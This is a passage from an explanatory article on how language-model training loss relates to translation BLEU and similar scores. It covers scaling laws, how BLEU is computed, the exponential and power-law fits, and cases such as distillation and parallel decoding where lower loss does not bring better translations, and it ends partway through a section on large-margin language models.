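# Predicting task scores from training loss: translation BLEU, its analogues, and the forecasting of events

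## What are training loss and BLEU, and why try to link them?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, to make the text in a large collection as probable as possible under the model. Training loss measures how far the model is from that aim. It is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next, and it falls as training goes on. BLEU scores machine translation, usually from 0 to 100, by comparing a system's output with human translations.

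Developers can read the loss at every step of training, but users of a translation system care only about the translations. Researchers have therefore fitted curves that convert loss into BLEU, and later into scores on many other tasks, to estimate how good a system will be before paying to build it.

### From token probabilities to loss

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a separate component, the tokenizer, cuts the text into. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

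Suppose a model reading the sentence "the cat sat down" gives "the" a probability of 0.2 as the first word, "cat" 0.1 after "the", "sat" 0.25 after "the cat", and "down" 0.4 after "the cat sat". The sentence then has probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.002. (Real models also predict an end-of-text marker, which this example leaves out.)

For long texts such products become too small to work with, so researchers add the probabilities' logarithms instead. The log-likelihood of the sentence is the logarithm of 0.002, or −1.609 − 2.303 − 1.386 − 0.916, which is about −6.21. Higher values, which are closer to zero, are better. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

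Cross-entropy loss, or simply loss, is the same quantity with its sign reversed, averaged over the tokens, which gives 6.21 / 4 = 1.55 nats per token. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write it as the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The loss doesn't depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong tokens, though that spread matters a good deal for BLEU.

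Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, here e^1.55 = 4.73. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) interprets it as the vocabulary size of a model that guesses uniformly, so on this sentence the model does as well as one choosing uniformly among 4.73 tokens.

Both numbers depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. If another tokenizer split "down" into two pieces and the model gave the whole sentence the same probability, the loss per token would drop to 6.21 / 5 = 1.24, even though the model's predictions were no better. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing by the length of the text in bytes. The 6.21 nats equal 8.97 bits (one bit is 0.693 nats), and the sentence is 16 bytes long including spaces. Under either tokenizer, that gives 8.97 / 16 = 0.56 bits per byte.

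*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte as a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer, and many papers use it that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that it still depends somewhat on the tokenizer. They tested untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Bits per byte is still the better unit for comparing models with different tokenizers, but a small gap between two such models may come from the tokenizers alone.

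### Three losses that share a name

Pre-training loss is a general model's loss on the broad text it is trained on, such as web pages, books and code, or on similar text that developers hold out of training. When training goes through the data only once, each batch is new to the model when the loss is computed, so the training and held-out losses are nearly equal.

The held-out loss of a translation model is narrower, because it measures only how well the model predicts the tokens of the human translation, given the source sentence. The model learns from pairs of sentences, and the loss is computed on pairs kept out of training.

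Task loss is a model's loss on the correct answers to a particular task. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the example of a school science question about what keeps mould spores out of the respiratory system. The task loss is the loss on the words "breathing mask", given the question, and excludes the tokens of the question itself. Held-out translation loss is in effect the task loss of a model trained only on translation.

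This distinction limits what the classic BLEU studies can show. Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained models of 393,000 to 56 million parameters to translate German, Russian and Chinese into English, and compared their BLEU with their loss on held-out news and film subtitles. The models had no general pre-training. BLEU followed a regular curve against translation loss, but that alone does not show that a general model's pre-training loss predicts BLEU.

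To get that far, one has to know how pre-training affects translation loss. Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*. They pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in one or two languages, fine-tuned checkpoints from that run on translation, and recorded the translation loss and BLEU. The results depended heavily on how well the languages of the pre-training text matched the translation task, and one can't judge that match from the pre-training loss alone.

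### The basic scaling law

Loss is attractive as a starting point because it falls in a regular way as models grow. The standard formula is

L = E + A/N^a

where L is the loss and N the number of parameters. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because the text itself is unpredictable; no amount of training reveals the next digit of a stranger's phone number. A/N^a is the reducible part. The constant A sets its size and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. Researchers obtain E, A and a by fitting the formula to a set of trained models.

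Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that the loss of models of images, video and mathematics problems followed a power law plus a constant as parameters or computing power increased. They interpreted the constant, E, as an estimate of the entropy of the data, which is the loss of a perfect predictor, and the power-law part, the reducible loss, as an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large model with infinite data would match the data exactly.

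Data matters as well as size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, has a third term, B/D^β, for a model trained on only D tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later read 240 of its data points off a published chart and found that the original fit was faulty, partly because the optimiser had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01 and a = 0.3478. With unlimited data, those constants give the following losses:

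| Parameters | Reducible part (nats per token) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.80 | 2.61 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 0.16 | 1.98 |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the reducible part of the loss by about 2.2. The total loss falls by 0.44 nats with the first increase and by only 0.20 with the second, because the floor does not change.

Leaving out the floor can make predictions less accurate. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study, had no floor. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a test of such a formula on Pythia, a family of open models. A power law without a floor, fitted to five smaller models, predicted a loss for the 12-billion-parameter model that was 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor cut the average error of the held-out predictions from 22% to 6%.

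Nobody knows the value of E for natural language. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate it meaningfully even from the largest language models of 2020. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set it at 0.317 nats per byte for recent web text, but also worked with a range from 0.26 to 0.33. The closer a model's loss gets to E, the more a forecast of that loss depends on where E lies in that range.

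### BLEU, step by step

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the score in *BLEU* (2002) because human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers needed to check changes daily. The score uses counts of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words.

Suppose the human reference is "the committee approved the new budget late on Monday", and a system outputs "the committee approved the new budget the Monday".

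BLEU first compares single words. All eight words in the output occur in the reference, but "the" appears three times in the output and only twice in the reference, so BLEU counts it twice. This limit, called clipping, stops a system from scoring well by repeating common words. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, an output consisting of "the" seven times gets 2/7 instead of 7/7. BLEU applies the same procedure to runs of two, three and four words.

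| Length of run | Clipped matches | Runs in the output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 2 words | 5 | 7 | 0.714 |
| 3 words | 4 | 6 | 0.667 |
| 4 words | 3 | 5 | 0.600 |

BLEU combines the four precisions by taking their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Here the product is 0.25, so the geometric mean is 0.707. Precision drops steeply as the runs of words get longer, so single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average.

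Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a system could print only the two or three words most likely to be correct. BLEU therefore applies a brevity penalty, which multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c) when the output's word count, c, is smaller than the reference's, r. With c = 8 and r = 9, this factor is 0.882. The final score is 0.707 × 0.882 = 0.624, or 62.4 on the 100-point scale.

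A correct translation can lose points too. "Late on Monday the committee approved the new budget" has the same meaning and words as the reference, but it scores 74.8 (ignoring capital letters) because the change of order breaks some of the longer runs. Papineni and colleagues accepted unfair scores on single sentences and relied on averaging. BLEU adds up the matches over a whole test set before dividing, and applies the brevity penalty to the set as a whole. A BLEU score means little without its test set, since it depends partly on the number of reference translations. One human translator got 25.7 against two references and 34.7 against four.

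### From compute to loss to score

The main practical reason to link the two measures is to save money. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in developing a model, experiments now cost more than the final training run. Loss suits small experiments because it uses every token of the held-out text, needs no generated output and usually changes smoothly. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor, and tested the predictions on a model of 268 million. No law was visible with 4 combinations of training settings per model size, and an accurate one required 256.

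The same authors note that attempts to predict task scores directly from model size and data have had mixed results. Many researchers therefore predict the loss first. They use the scaling law to estimate loss from the amount of computation, which is roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations for N parameters and D training tokens. They then use a separately fitted curve to convert that loss into a score.

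Both links are empirical, but the link from loss to score is looser. Ordinary training directly reduces the loss but doesn't use BLEU. The two also measure different things, as Lee, Tran and colleagues (2020) set out formally in *On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation*. Log-likelihood is computed from the probability the model gives the reference, while BLEU compares the reference with one output, ideally the most probable translation under the model.

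An invented example shows why no theorem can guarantee that a model with lower loss will have higher BLEU. Model A gives the reference translation a probability of 0.30 and a garbled sentence 0.35. Model B gives the reference 0.25 and no other sentence more than 0.05. Model A has the lower loss on this sentence, 1.20 nats against 1.39. But Model A's most probable output is the garbled sentence, while Model B's is the reference, which has a BLEU of 100.

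The output also depends on the decoder, the procedure that picks a translation from the model's probabilities. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) ran a single English–German model with several decoders, so the loss stayed the same while BLEU changed. Beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partial translations at each step, gave a BLEU of 30.3. An exact search for the most probable translation gave 2.1, because for 51.8% of the sentences the most probable output was empty. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued that the problem is the search for a single best output, which typically holds so little of the total probability that it is almost arbitrary.

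It is therefore a little surprising that loss and BLEU move together. Gordon and colleagues offer an intuition based on perplexity. If you drew a translation's words at random from the model's probabilities, the share of single words it got right would be roughly one divided by the perplexity. For the cat sentence, that is 1/4.73, or 21%. Lower loss raises this share, so BLEU counts more matches. Gordon and colleagues present this only as an intuition, because real systems use beam search and BLEU also counts longer runs of words, whose relation to perplexity is unclear.

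## How does BLEU change as a translation model's loss falls?

In 2021, two research groups published formulas relating BLEU to loss. Gordon and colleagues, who trained small models, found that BLEU rises exponentially as loss falls. A group at Google trained much larger models and described its results with a power law. When fitted to the same measurements, the two formulas give almost the same curve and diverge only at losses well below those measured.

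### An exponential for small models

Gordon and colleagues trained Transformers, the neural network design behind most modern language models, in six sizes. They had 28.3 million sentence pairs for German–English, 35.9 million for Chinese–English and 51.1 million for Russian–English, and gave each model a random half, quarter, eighth and so on, down to about 0.1% of the data. The models' losses therefore differed for two reasons, size and amount of data. For each language pair, the BLEU scores followed the curve

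BLEU = C × e^(−kL)

where L is the held-out loss in nats per token. C is the BLEU that the formula gives at zero loss, and k sets how steeply the score climbs. Lowering the loss by a fixed amount multiplies BLEU by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. Both constants can differ between language pairs.

In an invented example, one translation model has a loss of 2.0 and a BLEU of 20, and a better model for the same language pair has a loss of 1.6 and a BLEU of 28. The drop of 0.4 nats multiplied BLEU by 1.4, so in the formula BLEU = Ce^(−kL), where L is the loss, k = ln(1.4)/0.4 = 0.84 and C = 107.6. Another drop of 0.4 nats should multiply BLEU by 1.4 again, to about 39.

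The relation was fairly regular at high scores and became noisy below a BLEU of 15. The paper doesn't explain the noise, but BLEU's geometric mean includes the precision for four-word runs, and a weak system matches so few of these that a handful more can move the score. This makes it harder to save money by estimating the curve from the models that are cheapest to train, because their scores are the least informative about it. The choice of scoring program mattered less. When Gordon and colleagues joined the subword pieces back into ordinary text and scored it with SacreBLEU, a standard program, the points scattered slightly more but kept the same shape.

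Changing the size of the subword vocabulary did change C, but did not seem to change k. Translation systems usually build this vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Gordon and colleagues studied the effect of that size in Japanese–English systems that Xuan Zhang and Kevin Duh had trained for a 2020 study.

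A change in C alone is slightly odd. If a new vocabulary only cut the same text into more tokens, and the model gave every sentence the same probability as before, all the losses per token would shrink by the same factor, which would change k but not C. Adding a fixed number of nats to every loss would change only C, but the paper does not explain why a new vocabulary should do that. If the pattern holds, a developer who switches vocabulary can keep the old k and needs only a model or two to find the new C.

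### Why the curve might be exponential

Because perplexity P is e^L, the same law can take the form

BLEU = C × (1/P)^k

As before, 1/P is roughly the share of single words that a randomly drawn translation gets right. If BLEU were this share expressed as a percentage, k would be 1 and C would be 100.

This simple relationship doesn't hold with beam search or for longer runs of words. Gordon and colleagues note that the expected precision for two-word runs is not, in general, (1/P)². Suppose a model gives four successive words of the reference the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their geometric mean, 1/P, is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. But the chance of getting a neighbouring pair right, averaged over the three pairs, is 0.30, because the two easy words are next to each other. Two models with the same perplexity can therefore differ in how many longer runs they match. The exponential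 describes the results of these experiments, and Gordon and colleagues don't attempt a causal explanation.

### From loss to data, and from data to money

The same study has a formula for the loss itself:

L = [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/D]^α_D

Here N is the number of parameters (leaving out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers), D is the amount of training data in bytes, and the other symbols are fitted constants. When the model is large enough for data to be the only bottleneck, the first term vanishes and the formula shrinks to

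L = (D_C/D)^a

where a is short for α_D. Across the three language pairs a was between 0.35 and 0.43, so doubling the data divides the loss by 1.27 to 1.35. Parameters did much less. Their exponent was 0.11 to 0.13, and doubling the model's size, with data no obstacle, divides the loss by only 1.08 or 1.09. The exponents were also stable: when Gordon and colleagues refitted them using only the smaller subsets of the data, none moved by more than 0.026.

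Putting this loss into the exponential gives BLEU directly from the amount of data:

BLEU = C × exp(−K/D^a), with K = k × D_C^a

(The printed version of the formula lacks the minus sign. Without it, BLEU would fall as the data grew.)

The invented language pair illustrates the combined formula. Suppose a is 0.4, so each doubling of the data divides the loss by 1.32, and the model with a loss of 2.0 was trained on all the data that exists today.

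| Data | Loss (nats per token) | BLEU | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 2.64 | 11.7 | |
| Today's | 2.00 | 20.0 | 8.3 |
| 2 times | 1.52 | 30.1 | 10.1 |
| 4 times | 1.15 | 40.9 | 10.9 |
| 8 times | 0.87 | 51.7 | 10.8 |

Translation researchers had long observed that doubling the data adds a roughly fixed number of BLEU points, and Gordon and colleagues wanted a firmer basis for that rule of thumb. In this example, the gains are close to constant over several doublings. They are largest around the point where BLEU equals C/e, or 37% of C, and shrink on either side. The formula can't hold indefinitely. It has no irreducible loss, so with unlimited data the loss would fall to zero and BLEU would rise to C, which here is 107.6, above the maximum possible score of 100.

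Gordon and colleagues used the combined formula to estimate the cost of improving translation from Tagalog and Swahili into English. They had fewer than 50,000 sentence pairs for each language. They trained a 12-layer model on 50%, 60% and so on up to 100% of the data, with five different shufflings, and extended the fitted curve to larger datasets. They assumed that human translators charge about 10 cents a word, so about $60,000 would buy some 600,000 words and roughly double either dataset. They projected that this new data would raise BLEU by around 10 to 15 points.

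This is a projection from small, noisy experiments, and nobody bought the data to check it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the scatter in the relation between loss and BLEU at this scale makes the figure less reliable. They suggest buying data in batches and redoing the forecast after each one. They also note that test sets for such languages usually come from a narrow domain, so a high BLEU would not mean that the system translates well in general.

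When Gordon and colleagues trained models with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens on less than 5 megabytes of text (about 40,000 sentence pairs), the loss stopped following the power law and levelled off at 7.8 nats. A model that predicts tokens only from their frequency in English gets about 7 nats, and they suspect that their models were learning little more than these frequencies. With a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, the losses followed the power law again. They advise distrusting any extrapolation from losses near or above the frequency-only level, and avoiding subsets of the data that contain less than half of the vocabulary.

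### A power law for large models

Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained larger models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*. The smallest had 92 million parameters outside the embeddings, more than the largest in the other study, and the largest had about 3 billion. They trained the models to translate between English and German, in both directions, on about 2.2 billion sentence pairs from the web, so that a shortage of data would not limit the models' performance.

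Their models have two parts, an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Ghorbani and colleagues made first one part deeper and then the other, from 2 layers to 64, and found that the total number of parameters was not enough to predict the loss. They needed a formula with both sizes:

L = A × (M_e/N_e)^(p_e) × (M_d/N_d)^(p_d) + E

N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, M_e and M_d are the corresponding numbers for a baseline model with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and E is the irreducible loss. To test the formula, they fitted it only to models in which either the encoder or the decoder had been enlarged, then predicted the losses of models in which both had been enlarged together. On the English–German web test, the predictions explained 99.8% of the variation in loss, although some of those models were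 larger than any used in the fit.

The decoder's exponent was larger than the encoder's on every test set, so adding a parameter to the decoder generally lowers the loss more than adding one to the encoder. For a fixed total number of parameters, the formula predicts the lowest loss when the ratio of encoder to decoder parameters is p_e to p_d. The loss changes little near this optimum, and using the same number of layers in both parts, which puts about 55% of the parameters in the decoder, gave almost the same loss.

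Ghorbani and colleagues then compared the loss with BLEU, using checkpoints from throughout training as well as finished models. For good models they found

BLEU = c × L^(−p)

Under this law, lowering the loss by a fixed percentage multiplies BLEU by a fixed factor. Under the exponential, lowering the loss by a fixed number of nats has that effect.

The formula held only on test sets where the reference was natural text. For these, someone had written the sentences in the target language, a translator had put them into the source language, and the model had to translate them back. The formula broke down on test sets made in the opposite direction.

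Even on natural text, models with enlarged encoders followed a different curve from models with enlarged decoders, with higher BLEU at the same loss and a larger fitted exponent p. This complicates the advice to put parameters into the decoder, because the choice that lowers the loss fastest may not raise BLEU fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from the architecture or from the beam search, whose settings they had tuned only for the baseline model. Models with shallow decoders (two to six layers) scored better than the power law predicted, and early training checkpoints also deviated from it on some test sets.

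### Nearly straight lines for other scores

Two years later, some of the same researchers studied models that translate into or out of several languages. In *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues (2023) trained more than 200 of these models, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and varied how much of the training went to each language pair. In place of BLEU, they measured translation quality with BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings of translations, and ChrF, which counts shared runs of characters rather than words.

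BLEURT and ChrF both had an almost linear relation with loss. The BLEURT result comes from English–German translation of news, by models that had also learned English–French. The ChrF result is for the same language direction, on held-out text from the same collection as the training data. The relation was close enough that Fernandes and colleagues could apply their scaling formula for loss directly to ChrF, and it described the trade-off between German and French quality almost as well as it described the losses.

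A straight line can be consistent with the two curves. BLEURT and ChrF are different scales from BLEU and their relationship to loss may curve differently. Almost any smooth curve also looks straight over a short enough range.

### The same two points, three formulas

For the invented language pair, an exponential through the two measurements has k = 0.84 and C = 107.6. A power law through them has p = ln(1.4)/ln(2.0/1.6) = 1.51 and c = 56.9. A straight line through them rises 20 BLEU for each nat the loss falls.

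| Loss | Exponential | Power law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (measured) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.8 | 23.7 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| 1.6 (measured) | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| 1.4 | 33.1 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| 0 | 107.6 | infinite | 60.0 |

Between the two measured points, the formulas differ by about half a BLEU point at most, which would be hard to see in a scatter of real systems. A model at 1.4 nats might not distinguish the exponential from the power law either, since they are still only about one point apart there. At 1.0 nats they differ by more than ten points.

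Both curves must fail at a low enough loss, because BLEU cannot exceed 100. The exponential passes 100 at a loss of 0.09 and the power law at 0.69. A real system would not reach losses that low, since most sentences have several good translations and no model can predict with certainty which one the human translator chose. But the curves still give different forecasts at the irreducible loss, the lowest any model could reach. If that loss were 1.0 nat for this test set, the exponential would put the best attainable BLEU at 46 and the power law at 57, and the two original measurements give no reason to prefer either.

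Both formulas are therefore local fits, good for estimating scores between trained models and a short way beyond them. For a longer forecast, the choice of formula matters as much as the data, and neither of the 2021 papers compares its formula with the other's.

### Have newer studies refitted the curves?

These founding results come from models trained only to translate. Large language models, which are first trained on general text, now do much of the translation. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have refitted BLEU against loss for such models, though several have done similar work.

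The nearest attempts are from 2024. Isik and colleagues tested the exponential on their pre-trained and fine-tuned model and found support for it in English–German translation but not in English–French. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024) trained six models from scratch on translation alone, but with the architecture of large language models, which has no separate encoder. From the 70-million-parameter model to the 6.9-billion-parameter one, BLEU rose from 29.6 to 36.1 on general text and from 44.6 to 58.3 on financial documents. BLEU rose as loss fell, but they did not fit a formula to the relation.

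They had trouble predicting loss from model size. A power law in model size, fitted to the five smaller models, estimated the largest model's loss poorly. A formula that also included the amount of data did better, but not when they left more models out of the fit. Any error in the predicted loss carries over into a BLEU forecast based on it.

More recent work tends to leave out the loss and relate translation scores directly to scale. Shang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation*, adapted Google's open Gemma 3 models to 46 languages and plotted translation scores against model size and amount of data. Before adaptation, the models' average scores for translation into English, on a version of BLEU for many languages, were 9.0 with 270 million parameters, 30.7 with 1 billion, 40.0 with 4 billion and 44.3 with 12 billion. *OWLS* (2025), a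 study of speech models, fitted BLEU for speech translation directly as a power law in scale.

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, related BLEU to perplexity in large language models, but they compared languages within each model rather than better and worse models. They tried to predict BLEU for pairs of 18 languages from the model's perplexity on ordinary text in each language. Perplexity explained 4.6% of the variation in BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2% for Aya-23-8B, while scores on a multilingual knowledge test explained 74% and 51%. Putting both perplexity and BLEU on logarithmic scales improved the fit for Llama only a little, and Brinton and colleagues chose not to treat such gains as evidence for an exponential or any other particular curve. The 2021 laws apply to one language pair at a time, so the weak result does not refute them, but it does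 mean that a curve fitted on German can't be used to predict BLEU for Turkish from Turkish perplexity.

The exponential also fits some tasks outside translation. *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a study of how to mix languages in pre-training, tried several formulas for predicting accuracy on six English tasks from pre-training loss. The best was a × e^(−L) + b, which explained 84% to 99.6% of the variation, depending on the task. Since e^(−L) is 1/P, this is Gordon and colleagues' formula with k fixed at 1 and a constant added. The constant is useful for multiple-choice tests, where guessing gets some answers right.

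## When does a lower loss fail to bring better translations?

The curves relating BLEU to loss come from models that share a design and a training method. But developers also have to choose a design, a training method and sources of pre-training text. For each of these choices, researchers have found cases where the model with the lower loss translated worse.

### Different kinds of model

Lee and colleagues compared three families of models on five translation tasks: English to German and English to Romanian, each in both directions, and German to English for transcripts of TED talks. One family consists of ordinary autoregressive Transformers, which write a translation one token at a time, with each choice depending on the tokens already written.

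The other two families generate all the tokens at once, which is several times faster. To make the tokens fit together, these models first set the values of hidden numbers called latent variables, and every token depends on those values. The two families differ in their prior, the probability distribution over latent values for a given source sentence. The Gauss models use a simple bell-shaped distribution, while the Flow models use a normalizing flow, which turns a bell-shaped distribution into a more complicated one through a chain of reversible steps.

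The table gives their English-to-German results. The log-likelihoods are per token, so reversing the sign gives the loss on the human translations. The last two columns are for models trained by distillation, which comes up below.

| Model | BLEU | Log-likelihood | BLEU, distilled | Log-likelihood, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-small | 24.54 | −1.77 | 24.94 | −2.36 |
| Transformer-base | 28.18 | −1.44 | 27.86 | −2.19 |
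| Transformer-big | 29.39 | −1.35 | 28.29 | −2.13 |
| Gauss-base | 15.74 | −1.51 | 24.54 | −2.44 |
| Gauss-large | 17.33 | −1.47 | 25.53 | −2.24 |
| Flow-small | 18.17 | −1.41 | 21.98 | −2.13 |
| Flow-base | 18.57 | −1.23 | 21.82 | −2.05 |

Within a model family, loss predicted BLEU well. The Transformers ranked the same by log-likelihood as by BLEU on every task, but this is a weak test because there were only three of them on the larger German tasks, two on the Romanian tasks and one on the TED talks. The checkpoints saved during training are better evidence. Across the English–German checkpoints, the correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU was 0.926 for Transformer-base, 0.831 for Gauss-base and 0.678 for Flow-base, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

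The relation between loss and BLEU disappeared across model families. Flow-base had the highest log-likelihood on all five tasks, but the Transformers had the highest BLEU. An exponential through the English–German results for Transformer-base and Transformer-big would predict a BLEU of about 31 at Flow-base's loss, but the actual score was 18.57. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on news and parliamentary proceedings and tested on TED talks, and vice versa.

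### Why writing in parallel separates the two

*On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (Huang, Tao et al., 2022) studies simpler parallel models that have no latent variables and predict each token independently of the others. In an example adapted from the paper, human translators render a phrase as "no problem" half the time and "of course" the other half. An autoregressive model can give each translation a probability of 0.5, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per phrase.

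A parallel model has to set each word's probabilities separately. Its loss is lowest when it splits the first word evenly between "no" and "of" and the second evenly between "problem" and "course". The correct translations, "no problem" and "of course", then each have a probability of 0.25, but so do "no course" and "of problem". The loss is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and the model is as likely to produce nonsense as a correct translation. Another parallel model might give "no" and "problem" 0.95 each. Its loss is 3.05 nats, more than twice as high, because it gives "of course" almost no probability, but its most probable output is a correct translation.

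Huang, Tao and colleagues proved that no such model can get closer to the true distribution than

C = H(y₁|x) + H(y₂|x) + … − H(y|x)

where x is the source sentence, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the translation, y is the whole translation, and H is entropy, the average unpredictability. C measures how strongly the tokens depend on one another. In the example it is ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 nats. For a standard English–German dataset they estimated C at 2.50 bits, and there a parallel model trained on human translations scored 15.3 BLEU less than an autoregressive one. On a synthetic dataset with a C of 0.92 bits, the difference was only 0.35.

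They also continued training one parallel model from the same checkpoint in two ways. Ordinary training raised the likelihood but lowered BLEU. A method that included distillation raised BLEU, but the model's perplexity ended about ten times as high as the other version's.

This explains only part of the result for the Flow models, because latent variables can in principle capture how the words depend on one another. But good latent values are hard to find. To estimate the likelihood, Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of values from a network that takes the human translation as an input. A new sentence has no human translation, so the model starts from the prior and refines the values step by step. With distilled models on English–German, four steps of refinement raised Gauss-base from 23.15 to 24.94 BLEU. Flow-base rose from 21.57 to 21.82 after one step and then stayed there.

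Lee and colleagues suspect that refinement often leads the Flow models to latent values that correspond to no real sentence. They do not establish how much of the mismatch between loss and translation quality comes from this, from the parallel decoder, or from the training objective, which for latent-variable models is only a lower bound on the likelihood.

### The true length as a head start

One complication in the comparison is that Lee and colleagues gave the latent-variable models the true length of the human translation when computing their likelihood. A Transformer's probability for a sentence normally includes the probability of stopping in the right place and of not stopping at any earlier token. The latent-variable models predict length with a separate component, and their likelihoods left out its errors.

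A rough calculation shows that this could matter. The length predictor chooses among 61 values, from 30 tokens shorter than the source to 30 tokens longer. Guessing uniformly would add ln 61 = 4.1 nats per sentence to the loss, or 0.14 nats per token for a translation of 30 tokens. Flow-base's lead over Transformer-big on English–German is only 0.12. A predictor that narrowed the length to ten equally likely values would add 0.08 and leave a lead of 0.04. Estimating a log-likelihood from a limited number of samples creates a bias in the other direction, because it tends to give too low a figure.

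So it is not certain that Flow-base was the better model of English–German text, but the conflict with BLEU remains. Even with the full 0.14 nats added, Flow-base's loss would be 1.37, between those of Transformer-base and Transformer-big, which scored ten points higher. The head start also can't explain the differences between the Flow and Gauss models, because both had it. On four of the five tasks, Flow-base had a much higher log-likelihood than Gauss-base but a similar or lower BLEU.

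### Training on another model's translations

Distillation breaks the link between loss and translation quality even more sharply, and within a single model family. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, developed this form of distillation to shrink translation models. They trained a large "teacher" model, used beam search to translate the source side of the training data with it, and trained a small "student" on those translations instead of the human ones. Their best student scored 1.7 BLEU higher than a model trained without distillation, or 4.2 higher when both took the most probable token at each step. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) notes that almost all work on parallel translation models relies on this method.

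In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, distillation lowered the log-likelihood of every model. For Gauss-base on English–German, it fell from −1.51 to −2.44, raising perplexity from 4.5 to 11.5, yet BLEU rose from 15.74 to 24.54. The Transformers' BLEU rose little or fell slightly. Distillation also turned the correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU across checkpoints from positive to negative, so BLEU and loss tended to rise together during training. The correlation fell from 0.926 to −0.758 for Transformer-base. With distillation, it was −0.897 for Gauss-base and −0.873 for Flow-base.

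This happens because the student learns from the teacher's translations, while the loss in these figures is measured on human translations. Human translators vary in their wording, but a teacher using beam search gives only one version of each sentence. In Kim and Rush's German–English experiments, the teacher assigned that version an average probability of only 1.3%. A student that closely imitates the teacher's chosen version has little probability left for other wordings.

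Suppose human translators choose wording A for 60% of sentences and wording B for 40%, and the teacher always produces A. The table shows how a hypothetical student changes during training.

| Stage | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss on human text | Most probable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.78 | A |
| Late | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.58 | A |

The loss doubles and the output stays the same. If the student gets better at grammar and vocabulary meanwhile, its BLEU rises. A parallel model also benefits if the teacher always chooses "no problem", because the student no longer mixes that phrase with "of course".

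A developer could instead measure the loss on held-out teacher translations, but it is not comparable with a loss on human text. Ghorbani and colleagues trained models on German text that another system had translated from English. Even the smallest model reached a loss of about 0.16 nats, and the models showed signs of overfitting. A loss that low would be remarkable on human translations, but here it reflects only how predictable the machine translations are.

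### A better score at a perplexity of 775,000

A change to a language model can raise BLEU while almost destroying the model's ability to predict text. In *Large Margin Neural Language Model*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2018) used an English language model to choose among ten candidate translations from a Chinese–English system. The system's own choices had a BLEU of 35.18 on the development set. An ordinary language model with a perplexity of 130 raised this to 36.17. Adapting that model to the translation data cut its perplexity to 78, but BLEU stayed at 36.17.

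They then trained the language model to separate good sentences from bad ones. For each human translation and each imperfect candidate, the training loss was

max(0, 1 − [log p(human) − log p(candidate)])

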